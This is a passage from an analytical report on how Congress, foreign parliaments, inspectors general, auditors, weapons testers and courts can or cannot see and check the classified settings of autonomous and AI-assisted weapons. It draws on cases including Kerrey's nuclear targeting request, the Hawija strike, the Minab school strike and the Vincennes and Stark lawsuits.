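Members of Congress get security clearances without a background investigation. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes an Air Force instruction under which these clearances are "automatic" once members take office. Members of the defence committees also have access to the department's special access programs, except for a few "waived" ones that officials consider extremely sensitive. Their aides must get clearances in the ordinary way and then need separate permission for each special access program.

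Sections 119 and 119a of Title 10 of the US Code set out what the Department of Defense must tell the committees. Section 119 covers special access programs. Section 119a, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, covers programs with lighter extra restrictions. It requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year on each program's costs and milestones, with a brief description. The department must normally notify the committees of a new program and wait 30 days before starting it. If waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, the department may start at once and notify them within ten days.

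These reports are mostly about money. A committee could read every report on the imaginary munition without learning that it had a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, let alone that someone had raised it. The Secretary may also leave out information that would harm national security, in which case only the chair and the senior minority member of each of the four defence committees receive it, or eight of the 535 members of Congress.

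In 2021 Congress also added a much broader provision to Section 119a, which bars the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from taking any action that would limit the committees' access to a classified program within their jurisdiction, or to information about it. This might help the committees obtain encoded settings. A rules-of-engagement card belongs to an operation and is hard to describe as a "program", but a confidence threshold inside a weapon could well count as information about one. The department would probably reply that a mission file is an operational order that happens to be stored in a weapon. Congress could settle the point by adding a line to the statute.

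A clearance and a seat on the right committee do not guarantee a member a copy of anything. Officials can say that the member has no need to know, or offer read-only access, in which they bring the document to a secure room and take it away afterwards. That may be enough for a ten-page policy, but it is a poor way to check software settings, because a member without a copy can't compare March's file with April's or show it to an engineer. A member who finds something alarming may be unable to describe it even to colleagues. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could read a threshold aloud on the Senate floor. But the Senate could punish the senator, and the department would be slower to share the next threshold.

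The department also controls which of its own people may talk to Congress. In May 2019, the Democratic chairman and the senior Republican of the House Armed Services Committee jointly criticised a memo on requests for operational information, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Leaders Criticize New DoD Memo Restricting Congressional Access*. Axios' *Hegseth* (2025) reported a wider restriction, dated 15 October, which requires Pentagon staff, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders who run operations, to get approval before they share any information with Congress. Two weeks later, members of the Senate Armed Services Committee had noticed no effect, according to The Washington Times (2025). The October memo could still matter for encoded settings, because a mid-level officer or engineer is most likely to know that a threshold has changed, and a senator is unlikely to know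 that person's name to ask for them.

### Seventeen months for a cyber directive

In 2018, President Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified directive on how the government approves offensive cyber operations. It let the President delegate defined powers to the Secretary of Defense, replacing an Obama-era process that required the President's approval. The national security adviser, John Bolton, announced that September that the government had loosened its restrictions, so Congress knew what to ask for. Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, described the contents as "the rules of engagement for certain cyber contingencies", as C4ISRNET reported, and recalled that the Obama administration had shared its own version.

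Thornberry and three other committee leaders from both parties asked for Trump's cyberwarfare directive in February 2019. They had not received it by July, and the House voted to require its release. Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump’s cyberwarfare directive* (2019) describes much less interest in the Senate. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired its cybersecurity subcommittee, felt no need to read the document after several briefings. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Joe Manchin, twice avoided saying whether he had seen it, answering only, "I've had some briefings."

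Rounds may have received an accurate account, but had no way to check it. A briefer chooses what to mention and can skip an exception that someone reading the text could notice. Seeing the original matters even more for settings, because a briefer could call an identification threshold "strict" whether it was 0.90 or 0.99.

That summer the White House counsel told Thornberry that the administration would follow the earlier practice, but the document did not arrive. Congress then put the demand, with a 30-day deadline, into the annual defence act, which the President signed in December 2019. Members read the directive in early 2020. Jim Langevin, the Democrat who had led the effort, complained that it had taken more than 17 months, but MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* quotes him as "now more confident that the necessary checks are in place".

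By then, Cyber Command had been operating under looser rules for more than a year. Around the 2018 elections, it had temporarily shut down a Russian troll farm, an office that spread propaganda online under false identities. If the directive had contained a serious flaw, Congress would have found it only after Cyber Command had acted under it. Langevin also wanted measures of success beyond the number of operations, because a sound approval process did not show whether the operations had worked.

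The House succeeded because both parties' leaders wanted the document and could attach their demand to a bill that the President needed. Congress has since used the annual defence bill to seek execute orders too, including in the dispute over American strikes on alleged drug boats. But administrations of both parties have long withheld directives. FAS reported that the Obama administration refused to give Congress the directive that set the terms for a review of nuclear forces. In 1992, government auditors found that no relevant committee regularly received copies of presidential security directives.

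### A senator asks for the nuclear targets

An earlier refusal concerned the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war until 2003. It assigned weapons to targets, so it was closer to encoded settings than to a general policy. Bob Kerrey, a Nebraska Democrat and the senior minority member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suspected that anyone who saw the target list would conclude that the country had far too many warheads.

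On 15 June 2000, more than half the Senate attended a secret briefing by Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, and Admiral Richard Mies, who commanded the nuclear forces. Senator Kerrey asked for details of the targets. The briefers first said they had not brought them, and Kerrey offered to reschedule. They then said some people in the room lacked clearance, and Kerrey suggested asking those people to leave. Finally they said only twelve congressional leaders could see the details. Kerrey was one of the twelve and had never been briefed on them.

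Over the summer, Slocombe said that the Secretary of Defense decided who could see the plan, but the Secretary, William Cohen, denied this. Cohen thought that the leaders of the Armed Services Committees had access, but at least one of them had never had the briefing either. Kerrey (2000) described these answers in a letter to Cohen in October and asked whether any member of Congress had access. Smalley (2000), in *Kerrey Rebuffed, Frustrated In Attempt To See Nuclear Targets Plan*, reported that Kerrey's staff had made a chart of the different answers. A Pentagon spokesman knew of no published guidelines on who could see the plan. Kerrey was about to leave the Senate and still had no reply. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing on the Nomination of Donald Rumsfeld for Secretary of Defense* (2001) records another senator raising the question a few weeks later. Rumsfeld replied that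 such decisions were the President's to make.

Kerrey had a clearance, a senior post and an obvious reason to ask, since Congress was paying for the weapons. The need-to-know rule stopped the request, and apparently nobody could say who applied that rule to Congress or by what standard. With a written standard, Kerrey could at least have challenged the decision.

The letter's best argument was that members of Congress could read the President's directive on targeting but not the plan, which Kerrey called "the only way of knowing" whether the military was following the directive. Readers of Directive 3000.09 are in much the same position with autonomous weapons. They can read that commanders must exercise appropriate judgment but can't see the thresholds a commander approved.

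The secrecy also had a better justification here than in the cyber case, because a leaked target list could help an enemy decide what to move or defend. FAS's *Guidance on Nuclear Targeting is “Tightly Controlled”* reported in 2012 that the Defense Department held fewer than twenty copies of the President's instructions, the most sensitive guidance. If only 20 people know a secret, telling ten more who are equally trustworthy raises the risk of a leak by about half, while telling ten more adds little if 200 already know. This is a reason to limit access to two or three senators rather than exclude them all.

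After the refusal, Kerrey argued from public facts. In *Strategic Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a Senate speech, Kerrey (2000) pointed out that a single Trident submarine could deliver 192 warheads, each several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and asked what enemy that would fail to deter. He could make this argument because the size of the arsenal was public. A senator worried about an autonomous weapon's confidence threshold would have no comparable public number to start from.

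### Parliaments that approve missions

Some parliaments have a say before their forces go abroad, but that doesn't guarantee they see the rules of engagement. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed deployments generally need the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house. Under a 2005 statute, the government's request must state the mission's task, area, legal basis, maximum number of troops, capabilities, duration and expected cost. The list does not include rules of engagement. The Bundestag may accept or reject the request but can't amend it.

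Dutch practice is less formal. Article 100 of the constitution requires the government to inform parliament before it sends forces abroad to uphold the international legal order. It does not call for a vote, although a cabinet would be unwise to proceed without majority support. The government's letter explains the mission and its risks, and can describe the rules of engagement in general terms without printing them.

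So neither procedure requires a government to show the chamber the rules themselves. Some members may have read them in confidence, but there is little public evidence of how often that happens. A mandate can also be much less restrictive than the weapon settings used under it. A German mandate might permit armed drones within one country for twelve months, and any configuration of the imaginary munition that kept it inside that country would comply.

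These parliaments have strong powers after something goes wrong. The Bundestag's defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and it did so after a German officer called in a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed many civilians. In a Dutch case a few years later, parliament waited much longer for the facts.

### Hawija

In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Explosives stored there blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood. The Dutch government puts the civilian death toll at 70 or more, while *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*, from the peace organisation PAX, puts it at 85 or more. Parliament received a detailed account only in November 2019, after Dutch journalists had connected the strike to the Netherlands. In 2020 the government set up a commission of inquiry under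 Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, which reported in January 2025.

The Dutch had not made their own full assessment of the danger. According to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), they approved the strike after an American investigation advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. The American-led coalition had far more intelligence than the Netherlands did, and according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*, the commission drew lessons about the coalition's set-up, among other subjects. States usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient asks permission before passing it on. Even with the Dutch minister's full cooperation, a Dutch member of parliament would therefore probably have needed American consent to check the American estimate.

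Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister in 2015, did not cooperate fully. She told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks, but the commission found that the weapons had been deployed remotely and that the pilot had no say. Parliament was therefore misinformed about where human judgment came into the attack, which is what legislators most want to know about an autonomous weapon. A parliamentary motion from May 2025, *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording* (Nordkamp and Van Baarle, 2025), cited the commission's conclusion that the cabinet had repeatedly given the lower house wrong, incomplete and late information, including about how the Dutch decided to use weapons.

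The ministry did not keep proper track of its own records either. The defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in March 2025 for the years of incorrect information. Later that month, video from the morning after the attack surfaced. The commission reopened its inquiry and delivered an addendum in January 2026, while a separate inquiry traced what had happened to the footage. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence explained in a letter that the video mattered partly because it helped show what the Dutch commander on the spot knew when writing the report on the strike.

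A country that buys an autonomous weapon from an ally could face the same problem for longer. The supplier might keep the classifier, the test results and the method of estimating civilian harm secret, leaving the buyer's ministry with little to tell parliament. The imaginary munition's estimate, for example, would have left out families further away who were killed when explosives stored inside the target blew up. Legislators would need to see the method to spot that omission. They have the most leverage before they approve the purchase, when they can insist that the contract let named members or their experts inspect the settings.

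### Legislatures and the five tests

Legislatures are most likely to pass the test of existence. Congress receives notice of most secret programs, and a parliament that approves missions knows roughly what forces it is sending. But legislatures learn much more about the weapons than about their settings. Section 119a does not require anyone to tell a committee that a munition has a ceiling on civilian harm.

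A legislative committee can read the rules it needs only if it asks for the right document. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* explains that detailed American rules sit in a classified appendix to an operations order, and quotes a retired general, Mark Martins, on how the standing rules are amplified at "as many as nine subordinate levels". A committee that asks for "the rules of engagement" could receive an honest answer that covers only the highest-level rules, when the numbers it needs are set at the lowest level. A request for every version of the configuration files loaded in a given month would be harder to sidestep.

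Working out the effects takes engineers, and Congress has fewer of its own than it once did. Its Office of Technology Assessment studied technical questions, some of them secret, for members. In 1988, the office warned of a significant chance that the software for President Ronald Reagan's planned missile defences would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has taken over some of this work, but a member reading a table of thresholds alone in a secure room still has nobody to ask how many civilian trucks would score above 0.95.

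None of the cases here suggests that a legislature can pass the test of use on its own. Kerrey could not compare the targeting plan with the President's directive, and Dutch members had to take a minister's word on what a pilot could do. Committees can summon witnesses and demand logs, but they have no routine way to confirm which file a crew loaded.

Time is a different sort of problem, because a legislature can choose to act early. It could refuse to fund a weapon until a committee has seen the range of values that crews may select, and then require a report whenever the department wants to go outside that range. The threat to withhold money is credible only if the bill passes. Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, note that Congress has no legal means of its own to enforce a statute against an administration that ignores it, and must rely on its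 control of funding, investigations and impeachment. When they wrote in late October, the annual defence bill, which had finally forced the disclosure of the cyber directive in 2020, had been stuck in the Senate since July.

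## Inspectors general and government auditors

Senator Kerrey could not get the nuclear target list in 2000, partly because the Pentagon had no clear rule on which members of Congress might see it. But the department's inspector general has a written right of access. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013) describes an instruction that gave the office "expeditious and unrestricted access" to all records, including classified ones, once its staff had suitable clearances. Inspectors may also take copies, and nobody below the Secretary of Defense may refuse them. The department issued a newer version in November 2024.

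The inspector general's other powers are in section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*. The inspector general cannot be a member of the armed forces, decides which subjects to investigate, and has a general counsel who works only for the inspector general. The office can subpoena witnesses from outside the government, such as a contractor's engineers. The Secretary must send the office's twice-yearly reports to Congress.

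With these powers, an inspector could collect the hypothetical loitering munition's configuration files for March and April, compare them line by line, and ask an engineer why the confidence threshold had dropped.

### The Secretary's power to stop an inquiry

Federal law generally forbids department heads from blocking their inspectors general. Section 408 makes an exception for the Pentagon. An inquiry comes under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" if it requires access to information about any of five subjects:

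- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- criminal investigations by other defence units that relate to national security
- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

After the inspector general decides to examine one of these matters, the Secretary may forbid the office to start, continue or finish the work. The Secretary need only determine that the ban is necessary to preserve national security interests. The inspector general then has 30 days to notify Congress, including four named committees, and the Secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons, so Congress could wait two months for an explanation. The section gives Congress no vote on the ban and does not require anyone to publish the notice or the reasons.

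The Secretary may also let an inquiry go ahead but bar access to particular information. The U.S. Code (2010) did not yet include that power. It could be more useful than stopping the inquiry to a Secretary who wants to avoid a dispute, because evaluators could finish their work without seeing the most important file.

Encoded settings probably fall within the exception. A file with tomorrow's permitted area and time window closely resembles a sensitive operational plan. A confidence threshold that stays the same across missions is harder to call a plan, but the Secretary could invoke the exception's last category. Training records and approval forms are much less likely to qualify, so an inspector is more likely to see the paperwork around a setting than the setting itself.

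There seems to be no public example of a Secretary using this power. That is weak evidence that none has, since the committees can keep the statements to themselves. Deterrence is even harder to detect, because an inspector general who expects a refusal might choose a question that avoids the protected material, and an inquiry that nobody proposes leaves no record.

One recent case suggests that the power does not deter every awkward inquiry. In 2025 the office examined Pete Hegseth's own use of the messaging app Signal to share details of imminent strikes in Yemen. Its report that December found that he had broken department policy. Hegseth declined an interview but did not stop the inquiry. But the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested it, so stopping it would have been politically damaging.

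### The removals of January 2025

A President can also dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025, Donald Trump removed Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, and more than a dozen others. The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. That September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them all again.

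The removals did not change the office's legal powers, but they showed that an inspector general can lose the job overnight and not get it back, even after winning in court. The office has kept working. It published the Signal report under Storch's acting replacement and has opened sensitive inquiries since Platte Moring took over. It is impossible to tell from its published work whether it now avoids some subjects.

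### What the Pentagon's inspectors have examined

The most critical recent report concerns civilian harm. In 2022 the department adopted an action plan to kill fewer civilians and to respond better when its forces do kill them. In May 2026 the Department of War (DoW) Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) reviewed how the plan had been carried out. The public version has redactions, but its main findings are readable. The Intercept (2026) quotes the conclusion that the department "may not comply with its civilian casualties and harm policy", a policy that federal law requires. Officials on the Joint Staff and at regional commands told the inspectors that cutting the programme's funding and staff also increased the risk to American missions. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Stars and Stripes (2026)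 that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm.

According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, members of the House Armed Services Committee put the report's findings to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, and the senior Democrat, Adam Smith, told him, "You are in violation of the law right now". But the inspector general can only recommend changes. If managers reject a recommendation, the office lists it as "unresolved".

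A second inquiry concerns American strikes on alleged drug boats, which had killed nearly 200 people by May 2026, according to AP's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026) reported that the inspector general's office told Bloomberg News it had started the inquiry on its own initiative. That counts against the idea that section 408 deters the office from examining current operations. But the inquiry is narrow. According to the DoW Office of Inspector General's announcement, *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), inspectors will determine whether staffs followed the six phases of the military's standard targeting process, while critics of the strikes mostly ask whether they were legal at all.

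The war with Iran brought a third kind of work. Federal law requires a lead inspector general for an overseas military operation that lasts more than 60 days, and Senator Tammy Duckworth asked for an appointment, according to Government Executive's *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* (2026). Moring was appointed on 12 May. The first quarterly report, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), reports a cost of $33.4 billion by late June and 417 wounded American service members. Its chapters cover money, American losses and diplomacy. None is devoted to targeting or civilian harm, and the full mission statement is classified.

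The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Overseas Contingency Operations* web page mentions another, even more secret operation, which the Secretary designated in January 2026. According to the page, both the operation's identity and the contents of the inspector general's report are classified, though congressional committees have the report. The public knows only that the operation exists and that the inspector general is checking it, which makes the secret slightly shallower in Pozen's terms.

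### Auditing the process and examining the settings

An audit compares what people did with what they were required to do. In the boat inquiry, the standard is the six-phase targeting process. Inspectors could apply the same test to the imaginary munition, whose ceiling is 0.5 expected civilian deaths per attack, by checking whether lawyers had reviewed the file, testers had tried the weapon and the right officer had signed. The munition could pass all these checks even if the ceiling were 5, because none of them tests whether the ceiling itself is acceptable.

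To examine the settings, an inspector opens the file and checks whether its values are right. Some values have a clear standard. If the rules of engagement forbid strikes within 500 metres of a hospital and the file sets the limit at 300, the inspector has found an error. The confidence threshold has no such standard. An inspector who thinks 0.90 is too low needs test data to support that view, and would be disputing a commander's judgment instead of reporting a broken rule. Auditors therefore have understandable reasons to prefer checking values that have a clear standard.

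The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also mostly asks about process. It works for Congress, so section 408 does not apply to it. It can sue a department for records, except those of activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Pentagon applies its policy of "Responsible AI", meaning AI that is safe, trustworthy and lawful. Officials had told GAO of 378 uses of AI across the department, and those it looked at included automatic target recognition, which is close to what the munition's classifier does. GAO recommended administrative changes, which were to define the roles in a coordinating forum, decide how often it should meet, and deal with a staff shortage. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the responsible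 office had filled three of its ten posts by February.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported GAO's evidence that some AI projects, including weapons, do not closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The finding is useful, but the Pentagon writes the guidelines and can change them. A strategy it issued in January 2026 says that Responsible AI should use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. A project could comply better with the new wording without becoming safer for civilians.

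GAO's other recent work has similar limits. Its review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, looked at how officials buy such systems and share what they learn. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones, so an auditor who started from that list would have missed the most secret weapons.

### Testing what the settings do

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both the Secretary and Congress, comes closest to checking what a weapon's settings do in practice. The director's office oversees weapons trials in realistic conditions.

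Such trials take a lot of work. The earlier example assumed that the munition's software wrongly accepts 1% of civilian trucks. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, testers would have to show it about 300 different civilian trucks without a single mistake, because software with an error rate of exactly 1% would get through that many only about one time in 20:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trucks. They would also have to repeat much of the work for each new kind of terrain and after any significant change to the classifier.

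In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff roughly in half, to 46. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would expand the office's duties, making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. If both proposals were adopted, the office would probably have to rely heavily on tests run by the military services and their contractors, who want the weapons approved.

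GAO has also found weaknesses in the rules for those tests. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO concluded that key Pentagon policies do not describe specific processes for applying leading practices to testing, and that the services' own policies generally add little.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, near a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, though other counts are lower. The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to targets people chose in advance, so they were not autonomous weapons as the directive defines them. But the American military used AI software, which also has settings, to help find and process targets in the campaign.

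The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that outdated targeting data might have caused the Minab school strike. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets, and CNN's sources said commanders had ignored them for "expediency".

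AI features more prominently in a Bloomberg investigation from September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes the investigation, but its headline goes further than the evidence. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the problems included overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported that month.

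These accounts are largely compatible, because staff can rely too much on software that is working as its designers intended, and none of the reports identifies a particular setting as a cause. But almost all the sources are anonymous, and some may want to protect a commander, a programme or a contract.

The official inquiry has not settled the matter. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war, would lead a command investigation, WFMD reported. That is the most serious of the usual steps, and Just Security explains that many reports of civilian harm go no further than an assessment of whether American forces "more likely than not" caused it. The general submitted a report in April. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, found in July that Central Command still had the report and that only a handful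 of officers could see what the witnesses had said. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not received the usual request to review all the intelligence on the strike. An American official said the command investigation had replaced that review and blamed the delay on failures that went back years. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress made a new demand for the findings that month. By late November the Pentagon had still not released them.

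To find out whether settings played a part, an inspector would have to ask whether a different setting alone would have stopped the strike. Suppose the software could block any target whose intelligence was more than two years old (an invented limit). If somebody had switched that block off, the setting contributed. If the software gave a clear warning and a commander overrode it, as CNN's sources suggest, a person made the decision, although the inspector should still ask who had allowed officers of that rank to override warnings. If the database gave the wrong date for the intelligence, no limit on its age would have helped. The inspector would need several records to tell these cases apart.

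| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The target's database entry on 28 February, with its edit history | Whether anyone had recorded the school, and how old the intelligence was |
| The software version and settings in use that day | Whether old intelligence led to a block, a warning or nothing |
| Logs of warnings and overrides | Who saw a warning and who went ahead |
| The rules of engagement and targeting orders | Who could approve a target without a fresh check |
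| A working copy of the software | Whether another setting would have changed the result |

The inspector general could subpoena Palantir's engineers but would need the department to provide most of the other items in the table. Nearly every item concerns intelligence or operational plans, so Hegseth could use section 408 to withhold it. The logs may also be incomplete. The Senate committee's draft would require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, but a law passed now could not recover any data the software did not save in February.

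## Courts and freedom-of-information suits

Judges tend to end lawsuits over autonomous weapons before anyone produces the weapons' encoded settings. A suit that went further might obtain them, since each side in an ordinary American lawsuit can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The Secretary of Defense also has no power to stop a federal judge, though the Secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry into secret targeting data.

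Suppose the imaginary loitering munition mistakes a civilian truck for a rocket launcher and kills the driver, whose family then sues the United States and the company that built the classifier. The family would have to show that it has standing to sue, that judges may decide the dispute, that the defendants are not immune, and that it can prove its case without state secrets.

### Standing and political questions

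Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The driver's family would probably meet this test, but a campaign group that merely thought a confidence threshold of 0.90 was too low almost certainly would not. Secrecy makes the test harder to meet. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was secretly intercepting their calls, because they could not prove that it was. A court is therefore unlikely to consider a weapon's settings until the weapon has hurt someone.

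Under the political question doctrine, judges also decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. The doctrine ended a suit over an August 2012 drone strike in Khashamir, Yemen. According to the complaint, four missiles killed the imam Salem bin Ali Jaber, who had just preached against al-Qaeda, along with a local policeman, Waleed bin Ali Jaber, and three strangers who had come to see the imam. Relatives of the imam and the policeman said that the strangers were the targets, chosen for their pattern of behaviour, and that the drone's operators could have struck earlier, when the three were alone in the countryside. The relatives asked the court to declare the strike illegal.

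The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America*, in June 2017. Judge Brown applied an earlier ruling about an American missile strike on a factory in Sudan. Under that ruling, courts may decide whether the government had legal authority to act but not whether a military action was wise. The relatives' claims failed because they would have required a court to decide whether the strike in their case was "mistaken and not justified".

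The relatives also pointed to President Obama's 2013 rules for drone strikes, which were public by then. The court answered that Presidents who wrote such rules "did not concede authority to the Judiciary to enforce" them. On this reasoning, the truck driver's family could hold a complete copy of the configuration file, prove that the munition had exceeded its ceiling on civilian harm, and still lose. They would have a better argument if Congress had enacted the ceiling, since judges routinely interpret statutes. But the court also warned that a statute allowing judicial review does not by itself remove the political question barrier.

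Brown added a separate opinion criticising the doctrine the court had just applied. The judge wrote that the doctrine suits a rare, one-off response to a particular threat but is "wholly inadequate" for a standard procedure that the government will repeat hundreds or thousands of times. Brown was writing about drone strikes, but the description fits a confidence threshold even better. Robert Loeb (2017), in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, agreed that the ruling followed the court's precedents but thought the court was wrong to refuse to decide the claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

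### The Vincennes and immunity for combat

Another appeals court was more willing to hear cases that raise political questions, but the plaintiffs still lost. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for design defects.

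Judge Reinhardt (1992), in *Koohi v. United States*, held that courts could hear the dispute. Courts had reviewed military decisions that injured civilians before, including the navy's seizure of two Spanish fishing boats in the war of 1898, and these plaintiffs wanted only money. An order telling the navy how to operate would have been much more likely to raise a political question. Courts can therefore most easily hear suits for money, which come too late to change the settings in use.

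The relatives lost because the United States was immune from their suit. It can be sued only where it has consented, and the Federal Tort Claims Act withholds consent for claims arising from combatant activities "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court decided that an organised series of significant hostile encounters with another nation's forces was enough to count as a time of war. It thought that Congress did not want troops to worry about lawsuits in battle, that compensating only a few victims of negligence made little sense when war produces so many victims, and that few Americans would want to punish their own forces for such mistakes. The immunity applied regardless of how carefully the crew had acted.

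The court protected the manufacturers too, reasoning that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of care to people against whom the navy directed force in combat. It therefore never had to examine how Aegis had displayed the airliner's track or which doctrine statements the crew had activated. The truck driver's family would face the same obstacle if the munition had been used in combat against another country's army.

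The definition of wartime could matter in a current case. In January 2026, relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadian men, brought the first federal suit over the American strikes on alleged drug boats. OPB's *Families of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit over drug boat strikes* (2026) reports the relatives' account that the men had been fishing and doing farm work in Venezuela and were on their way home. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, relies partly on a law that allows suits for wrongful deaths on the high seas. The *Koohi* definition might not cover the strikes, because alleged smugglers are hard to describe as another nation's military forces. The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes* reports that in June the government asked the court to dismiss the suit for lack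 of jurisdiction, without addressing whether the killings were lawful.

Contractors now have less protection from lawsuits than they did. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to let a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan proceed with his suit against a contractor. The contractor had employed the bomber and allegedly failed to supervise him. The majority held that federal law does not block a claim just because it arose in a war zone, if the government neither ordered nor authorised what the contractor did. An older test still protects the maker of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of the dangers it knew about.

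For the imaginary munition, the company's defence would then depend largely on who chose each setting. If the department told the company to lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, the company could probably say that it had followed orders. If the contract allowed the classifier to accept 1% of civilian trucks and the company delivered one that accepted 3%, that defence would fail. Courts have not settled how much of *Koohi*'s separate protection for weapon makers survives, and Congress could restore wider immunity by statute, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in an August 2026 summary of the ruling.

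To show that the company had departed from the contract's specifications, the family would still need those specifications and the test results. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that, without immunity, the government's only way to resist such disclosures might be the state secrets privilege.

### The USS Stark

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, even one it is not a party to, when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after widows of civilians killed in the crash of an air force bomber asked for the accident report. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim, and the judge must find a reasonable danger to national security. Once these conditions are met, the privilege is absolute, however badly the plaintiff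 needs the evidence. The judges in *Reynolds* never read the report. When the air force declassified it decades later, it contained a description of poor maintenance and very little about the secret equipment on board.

Two lawsuits over an attack on the frigate USS Stark show how the privilege affects claims about an automated weapon. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of its crew. The Stark carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically, but it did not stop the Exocets. Iraq later paid more than $27 million in compensation for the deaths.

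David Zuckerbraun, administrator of the estate of a dead sailor, Earl Ryals, sued General Dynamics and five other contractors, alleging that they had negligently designed, built and tested the Stark's weapons. The government joined the case, and the Navy Secretary, H. Lawrence Garrett, claimed the privilege in a declaration that is still one of the more detailed public explanations of why ROE are secret. The navy had tailored the Stark's rules to the threats it expected the ship to face. Garrett argued that an enemy who knew them could attack "with greater assurance that an American response was prohibited", or raise its provocations step by step while it gathered its forces.

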